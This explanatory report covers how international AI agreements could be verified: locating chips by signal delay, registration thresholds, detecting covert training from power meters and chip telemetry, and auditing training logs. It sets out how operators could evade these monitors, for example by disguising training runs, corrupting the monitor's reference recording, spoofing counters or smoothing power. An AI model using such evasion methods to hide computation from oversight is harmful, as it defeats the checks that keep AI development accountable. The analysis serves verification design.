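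Permits can also reveal plans that operators might be expected to hide. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that operators in Xinjiang and Qinghai named the banned chips in documents they submitted to the authorities. This is good evidence that the operators wanted to buy the chips, but it doesn't show that they got them.

### What the estimate for Colossus 2 depends on

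Colossus 2 in Memphis is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 megawatts in August 2026, and the figure was still the same in November. The number looks like a satellite measurement, but most of it comes from the company. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 210 megawatts, a second of 220, and an expansion of "over 400". Epoch AI takes these to be the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment:

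(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

The images provide a check on that claim. Epoch AI calculated that the site could support about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment visible in June, and about 900 megawatts based on the gas turbines. Both estimates are within about 10% of the company's figure, so the filing is probably truthful.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. The filing lists about 440,000 chips, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. That is a quarter less than another Epoch AI estimate for the site, the 1.5 million on its general trends page.

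Without a filing, observers have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was probably buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less than half as much computing per watt. An observer who saw the cooling units and assumed Nvidia chips were inside would overestimate the site's capacity by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI is still revising the estimate, and its *AI data centers updates* records a reduction on 6 November 2026 from 184 megawatts and 89,000 H100-equivalents.

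### What remote detection misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Its *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, across 86 sites. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on the United States, and doesn't try to find every data centre below about 100 megawatts.

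That size limit is a problem for a verifier, though. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half days.

Some buildings are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but an operator trying to avoid detection might use it anyway. The operator might also generate its own electricity and so never appear in a grid operator's records. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, which is in Tennessee, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A search of only Tennessee's records would have missed that part of the power supply.

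Governments can do better than a research institute working from public sources because they have their own satellites, informants and intercepted communications. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. There is little public information for judging how well this would work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis keeps its own model for paying customers.

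### Checking location by signal delay

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm that declared chips are where they should be. Inspectors can count them and install cameras, or the chips can report their location remotely. Inspections could begin immediately, whereas remote checks require chips with suitable security features.

A simple location report would be easy to fake, so the best-known remote method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

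maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, or nearby on a slow network. Because an operator can add delay but can't remove it, the test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away.

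A fast answer proves only that something holding the key is nearby. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer, so a verifier would have to treat a long silence as a missing chip and send someone to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cautions that nobody has yet established how well some hardware-based methods work in practice.

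The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It does not specify which technique to use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help honest companies keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would not install it.

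### Registering anything above 16 chips

A stocktake also needs a threshold below which nobody has to report. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a very low one. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking their use. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and let the coalition monitor it.

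The definition of a cluster is meant to stop owners from passing off one large cluster as several smaller ones. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are networked to work on the same job, or have connections between their machines that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this speed is above almost any home internet connection but below what AI data centres use, so ordinary people shouldn't break the rule by accident. Sending a full update to the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at that speed would take more than four minutes.

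Critics have objected that 16 is far too low. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest known training run, so a limit of 64 would seem safe enough. But the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller. With 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed, 16 of them could reach that ceiling in two years:

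10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

A cluster of 64 chips would take six months. If better training methods keep reducing the computation needed, the models trained on such a cluster will also become more capable each year. So the limit of 16 makes sense for a treaty with such a low ceiling, but it is much harder to justify for a rule aimed only at frontier models. Sixteen H100s fill only two standard servers, and many universities and small companies that pose no threat to the agreement would have to register.

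The original rule had a gap. An operator could collect thousands of chips in groups just below the limit and train one model across them over the internet. The agreement already forbade this, but inspectors who found one group could not have shown that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI therefore added a second limit in April 2026, set at 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners have to register any cluster that exceeds either limit.

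The memory limit matters because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 with less than a third of the speed. The original rule would have allowed 50 A100s in one unregistered group, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, while the new one allows 16. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the software's working data, so the largest model that fits in one group drops from about 250 billion parameters to 80 billion. To train anything larger, the operator has to split the model itself between groups and pass intermediate results over slow connections.

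MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried, so they are uncertain. MIRI's claim that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong, because the small groups remain legal and unregistered, and the new limit only means more of them are needed. MIRI's better argument is that tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might talk, and that inspecting one site might lead to the others.

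### How much the last 1% could train

Plan A's case for verification starts from the claim that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. It is plausible that nearly all AI chips are in large sites, because chips work much better together and few organisations can afford many of them. Training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world, according to a Plan A estimate reported by Astral Codex Ten, and nobody could organise that in secret.

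But a government may not declare every chip it could. Smuggled chips alone make up about 3% of the world's stock, on Epoch AI's median estimate. Many of them may well be in large Chinese data centres, where the government could declare them if it wanted to. A government that planned to cheat would start by leaving those chips undeclared, since the other side has no complete record of them.

Even 1% is a lot of computing. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million, and 1% of that is 220,000. Suppose that all of them train one model for a year without a break, at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation:

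220,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP

That is more than five times the largest known training run. The estimate favours the cheater by assuming 40% utilisation, which Meta achieved in a purpose-built cluster. Chips scattered over many sites would achieve less, perhaps 10%. However, 8-bit training could double the totals, and the world's stock of chips has grown since 2025.

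| Share of world stock not located | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation | FLOP in a year at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| 3% (median estimate of smuggled chips) | 660,000 | 8.2 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

The first row matches the most optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range for what would escape monitoring. A scattered and inefficient project of that size could still reach almost seven times the European threshold. The 1% in the second row might not stand out from above either. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, it would need about 190 megawatts, which could be split between two sites, each below Epoch AI's usual size limit.

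Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agreement is for. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones, which seems right as long as the open projects have 99 times as much compute and can use much of it. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, so there would be no open projects to stay ahead. A cheater with 1% of the world's chips could reach 2,700 times the limit in a year.

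### From where chips are to what they do

A chip's location does not identify its user. Current American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, so a signal-delay check could correctly place a chip in Malaysia while the chip was training a model for a developer in Beijing. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret.

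Power capacity reveals just as little about what a data centre is doing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, ahead of Colossus 2 in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts. The computers there can draw that much power but may draw less. The page also warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several customers. Colossus 2 has three known users, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, and a complete inventory of its 440,000 chips would not show which user was training a model.

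## Telling training from other work by power and chip readings

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job chips are running from outward signs, such as electricity use, without reading the operator's code or data. Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested how well it works, including when operators try to disguise the job.

### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train one model together draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip to finish. In large runs this cycle repeats about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the cycle using published measurements. In that model, calculation takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. The power draw of a 100-megawatt training run would therefore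 swing by about 30 megawatts every second.

Swings like this worry the engineers who run power grids. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. An ordinary cloud data centre doesn't do this, because it runs millions of small jobs that start at different times. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a study of grid measurements, describes the exchange as a brief spike in power instead of a dip. The direction matters little for detection, since a spike or a dip repeats at every step.

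Inference also makes power rise and fall. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports repeated swings during steady serving, as the model alternates between reading prompts and generating answers. But a busy service constantly adds and drops requests, which changes the amount of work in each step, so the swings should not recur at regular intervals.

The training rhythm also grows faster with the number of chips than unsynchronized swings do. If 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts in unison, the total swing is 2 megawatts. If they swing independently, most of the swings cancel, and the typical total is about 100 times smaller, or 20 kilowatts. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports measurements that offer some support. In recordings of single servers, less than 4% of the variation in power fell between 0.2 and 1 cycles per second, compared with 30% for a rack of servers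 training together. The rack figure comes from only one rack, recorded for 152 seconds, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### Following a line that moves

A power spectrum shows how strongly a recording varies at each frequency. A steady beat once a second appears as a narrow peak, or line, at 1 hertz, while irregular variation spreads over many frequencies.

The steps of a real training run vary in length. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Even without such slowdowns, a 10% variation in length from step to step widens a spectral peak at 1 hertz to about 0.06 hertz, nearly 20 times the finest detail that a five-minute recording can show. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency will therefore often miss a training run.

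Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, follow the line with a Viterbi tracker, a method that researchers have also used in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

- It cuts the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates a spectrum for each frame, with 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
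- It compares each bin with the median bin in the same frame. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a bin 2.7 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 1.
- It searches for the best path through the frames, with one bin per frame. A path earns the contrast of every bin it visits and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames.
- It divides the best path's total by the number of frames and declares training if the result exceeds a threshold.

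In symbols, the score is:

V = (1/36) × maximum over all paths of (sum of contrasts − total number of bins moved)

There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the software doesn't have to try them all. The best path to a given bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame, so the software only has to keep 23 candidates at a time.

The penalty separates a drifting line from noise. A real line leaves a continuous trail of strong bins, so a path that follows it loses a point only occasionally. Noise also produces strong bins, but they are scattered, so a path through them either loses points for long jumps or includes weak bins in between. In one example, a recording of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would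 exceed it.

### What a meter on the building could catch

To test the tracker, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which one main job takes 90% of the computing power and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The tracker had to classify the main job as training or inference. When the operator did not try to hide training, the tracker detected every training run in the sample at moderate amounts of drift, and 96% at the largest amount. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady line but only 23% when the line wandered by 0.4 hertz.

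A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages the power over no more than half a second for each reading. If a meter averages over a full second, each reading covers about one complete cycle, so the highs and lows largely cancel and detection drops to 32%. Electricity bills cover far longer periods, so they can't be used to tell training from other work.

The researchers then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked, and tried eight ways of disguising a training run at various strengths. The detector still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute recordings in 43 of the 46 settings. The strongest disguise they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid training in 73% of recordings.

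That disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. In a test on a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, and a less effective version needed 267% more. For a run of 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation, 93% more computing is an extra 8.7 million H100-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu mostly assumed, that costs between $13 million and $26 million. A company might hesitate to spend that much, but a government that wanted to keep a run secret could easily afford it.

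The true penalty from disguising training could also be quite different. The test model had 30 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 13,500 times as many. Adjusting the training settings had already reduced the 93% to 81%. The researchers also tested the disguises one at a time, but an operator could combine them or find better ones.

### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a meter that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day:

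288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

So the tracker would raise about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year, at a data centre that does no training. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 data centres, ten of which are secretly training without disguising it. In a typical five-minute window, the tracker would flag nine or ten of those ten sites and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990. If the verifier inspected every flagged site, about half of the inspections would be wasted, and the tracker would produce a new list every five minutes.

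Watching for longer helps because a training run keeps producing alarms, while false alarms are rare and scattered. For example, the verifier could send inspectors only after ten alarms in one day. If false alarms are independent, an innocent site would reach ten on fewer than one day in a thousand. A disguised run that the tracker detects in 27% of windows would produce about 78 alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea, which lets the verifier stop at any time. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from an innocent site and work out p, roughly the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high. They then multiply a running total by:

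1 ÷ (2 × √p)

An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7. A window suspicious enough to have p = 0.01 multiplies it by five. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which rarely happens at an innocent site because the factors there average no more than one. The most suspicious result possible multiplies the total by about 35, so a blatant run could trigger the alarm after two windows, or ten minutes.

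This test should wrongly flag about 0.1% of innocent sites, however long the verifier watches. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days, which is consistent with that rate. Against the strongest disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not catch many more, because the total did not grow on average for 25 of the 200 disguised runs, and the test would probably never have flagged those.

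Longer observation also doesn't correct a false alarm with a permanent cause. If harmless equipment in the building has a steady cycle of about a second, it will raise the score in every window, and after a day the verifier will be almost certain that it has detected training when it hasn't.

### Other work with a regular beat

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model and tested them on several classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from inference. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of each load's recordings as training. The loads included a non-AI program with a regular cycle, inference with requests arriving at fixed intervals, and the circuit that manages a chip's power. On a real A100, that circuit produces a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, which is inside the range the tracker searches.

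A verifier could list the harmless spectral lines at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with their instruments. This would require access to the hardware before monitoring starts. The list would also have to include lines from permitted work that runs on a regular schedule, such as testing a model on a large set of questions.

Permitted training is a harder problem. If a site may fine-tune models or train below a compute threshold, its legal work will also produce real training lines in the meter readings. A line shows how often the training steps repeat, but not how many operations the run has performed in total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, addresses that question. Their later paper summarizes the answer, which is that energy readings put only a weak limit on hidden computation if the operator is determined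 to cheat.

### A probe on one chip's power cable

Readings closer to the chip contain more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) studies side channels, which are physical traces, such as heat or current, that reveal something about a computation. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

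Their classifier, tested on language models it had not seen, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing the most common category would have given about 55%. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the weights, a step that inference doesn't have. Updating the weights moves many numbers in and out of memory, which draws less power than calculating.

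Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training. When each disguise was left out of the classifier's training data in turn, the classifier still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the other only 48 to 88% of the time, although a rule designed to spot the weight update raised that to at least 98%. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

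The inference in this study was narrower than a real service's. The models read text but never generated any, and each recording contained only one kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) came closer to continuous monitoring. Its 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 included idle time, reading prompts, generating answers and training.

Kimpson recorded only the work that the operator had declared and built a model of it, rather than teaching a classifier what training looks like. The monitor raises an alarm when at least three out of five successive readings look unlike anything declared. This spares the verifier from guessing how an operator might disguise training, because any disguise has to look like the declared work to avoid an alarm.

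The test day included 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, hidden among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. But the alarm was already on when 47 began, so 141 is a safer count of the episodes that triggered their own alarm.

The test is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated answers for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those minutes, but the true rate during such work could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. Kimpson also left out the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

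Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's method on these new recordings. One version of the classifier, trained to resist disguises, detected all three test runs that mixed training with inference, but it also labeled every recording of the model processing prompts as training. The version without that extra training mislabeled only 2.4% of those recordings but missed one of the three mixed runs entirely. A classifier that works well in one laboratory can evidently fail on another's recordings, even when both use the same type of chip.

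### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's approach depends on recordings of declared work, called the reference. If the reference leaves out innocent activity, the monitor may raise constant false alarms. When the reference contained no idle time, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The verifier would notice these false alarms and make a new recording.

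It is much worse if the monitor fails without anyone noticing. The first part of the reference is used to train the monitor to recognize declared work, and the second sets how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson included idle time in the second part but not the first, the threshold became so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it looked as if it was working perfectly.

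An operator can deliberately cause the same failure by training a model while the verifier makes the recording. In a recording of about half an hour, a minute and a half of training completely hid the hardest of the test runs. The verifier therefore needs to control what the chip does during the recording.

They also need to record on several days. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation from other days. Inspectors should then run some training themselves to check that the monitor detects it. Plain training may be too easy a test, since the monitor could still detect it after losing the ability to detect the hidden run.

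Even with a perfect reference, the monitor can only show that the chip did something undeclared. It flagged undeclared non-AI programs almost every time, and it flagged training runs whose results were discarded just as it did real training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but is not yet evidence of a violation.

### Counters built into the chip

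Probes have to be bought and installed, but every recent Nvidia chip already reports its power draw, temperature, memory use and several other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs covered 162 different workloads, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

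Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. On types of chip it had not learned from, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised work. This matters because a verifier can't make new example recordings every time Nvidia releases a chip.

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender over five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. It caught every disguise it had already seen. It also did well on average against new ones, but in the last round, when the attacker could study how the previous classifier worked, some disguises evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised work when it had not seen that kind of disguise.

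This suggests that a verifier should keep the current classifier secret. That would be awkward in a treaty, because each side will want to examine the tool that could be used to accuse it of cheating.

False alarms are also a bigger problem here. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of observations, which usually lasted 30 seconds. If that rate applied around the clock, each chip would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and Colossus 2, with about 440,000 chips, would produce nearly 39 million. In practice, a verifier would combine readings from many chips over many hours, but the study does not test how well that works, and its largest machines had only eight chips.

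The main weakness of built-in counters is that the operator controls the software that reads them, and could send false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. The results therefore hold only if the chips can protect and sign their readings, which ordinary chips don't do in the way required. An external sensor avoids this problem because it belongs to the verifier, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

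| Study | Source of readings | Amount of data | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on up to 8 chips | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on a simulated data centre | 200 five-minute recordings per test and type | At least 96% caught | 87% of runs caught within a day |
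| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught | At least 99.9% of readings flagged |

The studies used different disguises, observation times and false-alarm rates, so these percentages can't be used to rank the methods, and it is more useful to compare them on practical grounds. One meter can cover a whole building, but it measures only the combined power of everything inside. Chip probes give more detail, but Colossus 2 would need 440,000 of them.

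A verifier could instead put probes on a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chips, 44 randomly placed probes would have a 99% chance of landing on at least one of them. But the operator could see the probes and use other chips, so inspectors would have to keep moving the probes without warning.

Internal and external readings can also be used to check each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with readings from a cheap smart plug at the wall during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell together almost watt for watt. Some of the disguised runs used a lot of extra power elsewhere in the computer, which the plug measured but the chip's counters didn't.

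### Data centres that smooth their power

Of the four studies, only the simulation looks at a whole data centre, and it has never been checked against a real one. Ko and Zhu could not test their model of training quantitatively because operators keep the necessary measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not compared it with measured power. If power use during real inference rises and falls more regularly than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

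Operators are also starting to remove the rhythm because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, not because they want to hide training. *EasyRider* proposes batteries and filters for each rack to smooth these swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths the power draw of a large training cluster, and reports that the software completely removed the pulses caused by training.

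A sensitive tracker may still detect power swings too small to disrupt the grid, and the simulated tracker worked well when the swings were partly smoothed. But Kimpson and colleagues did not model equipment that flattens the load entirely, which they acknowledge would erase the signal at the meter. If batteries do the smoothing, the verifier can put a meter between them and the chips, but this would not help against smoothing software, which runs on the chips themselves.

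An agreement could require operators to declare any power smoothing and let inspectors measure the power draw before it is smoothed. Otherwise, a flat reading could come from either inference or a training run whose power was smoothed for legitimate engineering reasons.

### Reinforcement learning and looser schedules

None of the four studies reports results for reinforcement learning. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) found in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that the two phases of reinforcement learning, generating attempts and learning from them, draw different amounts of power. Whether this difference produces a regular pattern in power readings depends on how the developer arranges the work.

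If the same chips alternate between the two phases, the whole cluster's power draw should change with each phase. But this cycle is probably far too slow for the tracker, which uses 16-second frames and searches only above 0.3 hertz. A model that writes 4,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second needs 80 seconds before it can start learning from the result, which puts the cycle at about 0.01 hertz. The cycle's length also changes as the model learns to write longer or shorter answers. The learning phase may contain a faster cycle, but it would be present only intermittently.

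Developers can also use separate chips for each phase. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that during the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the chips generating attempts drew about 600 watts each, while those adjusting the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent much of their time waiting. An inspector who assumed that the chips drawing the most power were adjusting the weights would pick the wrong ones. If both groups work continuously without waiting for each other, they may have no common cycle. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without regular synchronisation from their claims.

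A probe on an individual chip might work better, because reinforcement learning still has to update the weights on some chips, but the probe would have to be on one of them.

Power meters should still pick up signs of pre-training when it is spread over several sites. Even with a method like DiLoCo, in which the sites rarely exchange results, the chips within each site synchronise at every step. Each building's power draw should therefore keep a regular rhythm, although a smaller site produces a weaker one. But the verifier loses a way of linking the sites. In an ordinary synchronised run, all the sites move through the steps together, so matching rhythms in two cities would suggest that both were working on one model. Sites that train independently for a hundred steps at a time can drift out of sync, and each would look like a separate, smaller run.

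## Checking that declared work is what was run

Power readings can suggest that chips are training a model, but they can't show which model, what data it is being trained on or how many operations the run has used. The operator's records contain those details. Because the operator wrote the records, the verifier has to test them, preferably without repeating the whole run.

### Committing to the records

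The test relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. An operator can therefore commit to a file without revealing it by giving the verifier its fingerprint. If the verifier asks for the file a year later, only the original will match the fingerprint.

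A check of a training run then has five steps:

1. Before the run, the operator commits to the model's design, the training data and the starting weights.
2. During the run, the operator keeps adding fingerprints of the current weights to a log. Each entry also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones.
3. Once the log is closed, the verifier picks parts of the run at random.
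4. The operator supplies the weights and data for those parts. A machine that the verifier trusts confirms that they match the fingerprints and repeats the computation.
5. The machine compares its result with the next fingerprint in the log.

The order is essential. An operator who knew the samples in advance could do those parts honestly and invent the rest.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes committing to the data with a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each batch of text to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, repeating until only one remains. To prove later that a batch was included, the operator reveals only the fingerprints along one branch of the tree, about 20 for a million batches. The other batches stay secret.

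### Why snapshots tie a model to its history

A snapshot is a copy of the weights at one moment in the run. The weights at step 5,000, the next batch of data and the training settings together determine the weights at step 5,001. Each snapshot is therefore the result of one stretch of training and the starting point of the next, so a replacement would not match the training before or after it.

To pass off a secretly trained model as the product of a small, permitted run, an operator would need a series of snapshots and batches leading step by step from the declared starting weights to the finished model. If the verifier demands exact matches, faking such a series is presumably at least as hard as training the model honestly.

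The starting weights need their own check, since they may already be the product of undeclared computation. They should either be random numbers generated from an agreed seed or come from an earlier model with its own verified log.

A verifier who repeats one step of a run and confirms the number of steps can also calculate the run's total compute. If Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B processed 16 million tokens in each step, its 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 975,000 steps of 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP each.

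Storage is a serious constraint. One snapshot of a model that size takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of 975,000 steps would take 790 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. But if the full run takes 67 days, 100 steps last only about ten minutes, so the verifier would have to ask for a sample within that time, before the operator deletes it.

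The operator can let the verifier sample the whole run afterwards by keeping occasional snapshots and recreating the steps in between. With a snapshot every 1,000 steps, reaching a randomly chosen step means repeating about 500 others first, so checking 300 samples would take about 15% of the original run's computation. A snapshot every 100 steps reduces that to 1.5% but requires 7.9 petabytes of storage. Actual storage needs would be several times larger, because restarting a run also requires the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment.

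The verifier does a much smaller share of the work. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could repeat one step in about 13 minutes and 300 steps in under three days.

### How many samples are enough

The formula behind Shavit's chip inspections also works for segments of a log. If a share f of them is false and the verifier repeats n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

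With 1% of segments false and 300 samples, this gives:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more samples for a huge run than for a modest one. But smaller amounts of cheating take many more samples to find:

| Share of segments that are false | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run repeated, at one step per sample |
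|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

Random sampling is therefore likely to catch an operator who invented much of a log, but unlikely to catch a single false step. If an operator swapped in the weights of a different model at one step of an otherwise honest 975,000-step run, 300 random samples would have a 0.03% chance of including that step.

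A swap changes the weights far more than an ordinary step does, so the verifier can compare successive snapshots and always rerun the stretches with the largest changes, in addition to the random ones. An operator might spread the change over many steps, but each of those steps would then be false, and random sampling would be more likely to find one.

### When honest machines disagree

Two machines can run the same calculation correctly and get slightly different answers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can therefore change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

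An AI chip splits a long sum into parts that it calculates at the same time, and it can combine them in a different order on each run, which can slightly change the result. Any difference in the result produces a completely different fingerprint, so an honest operator would fail the test.

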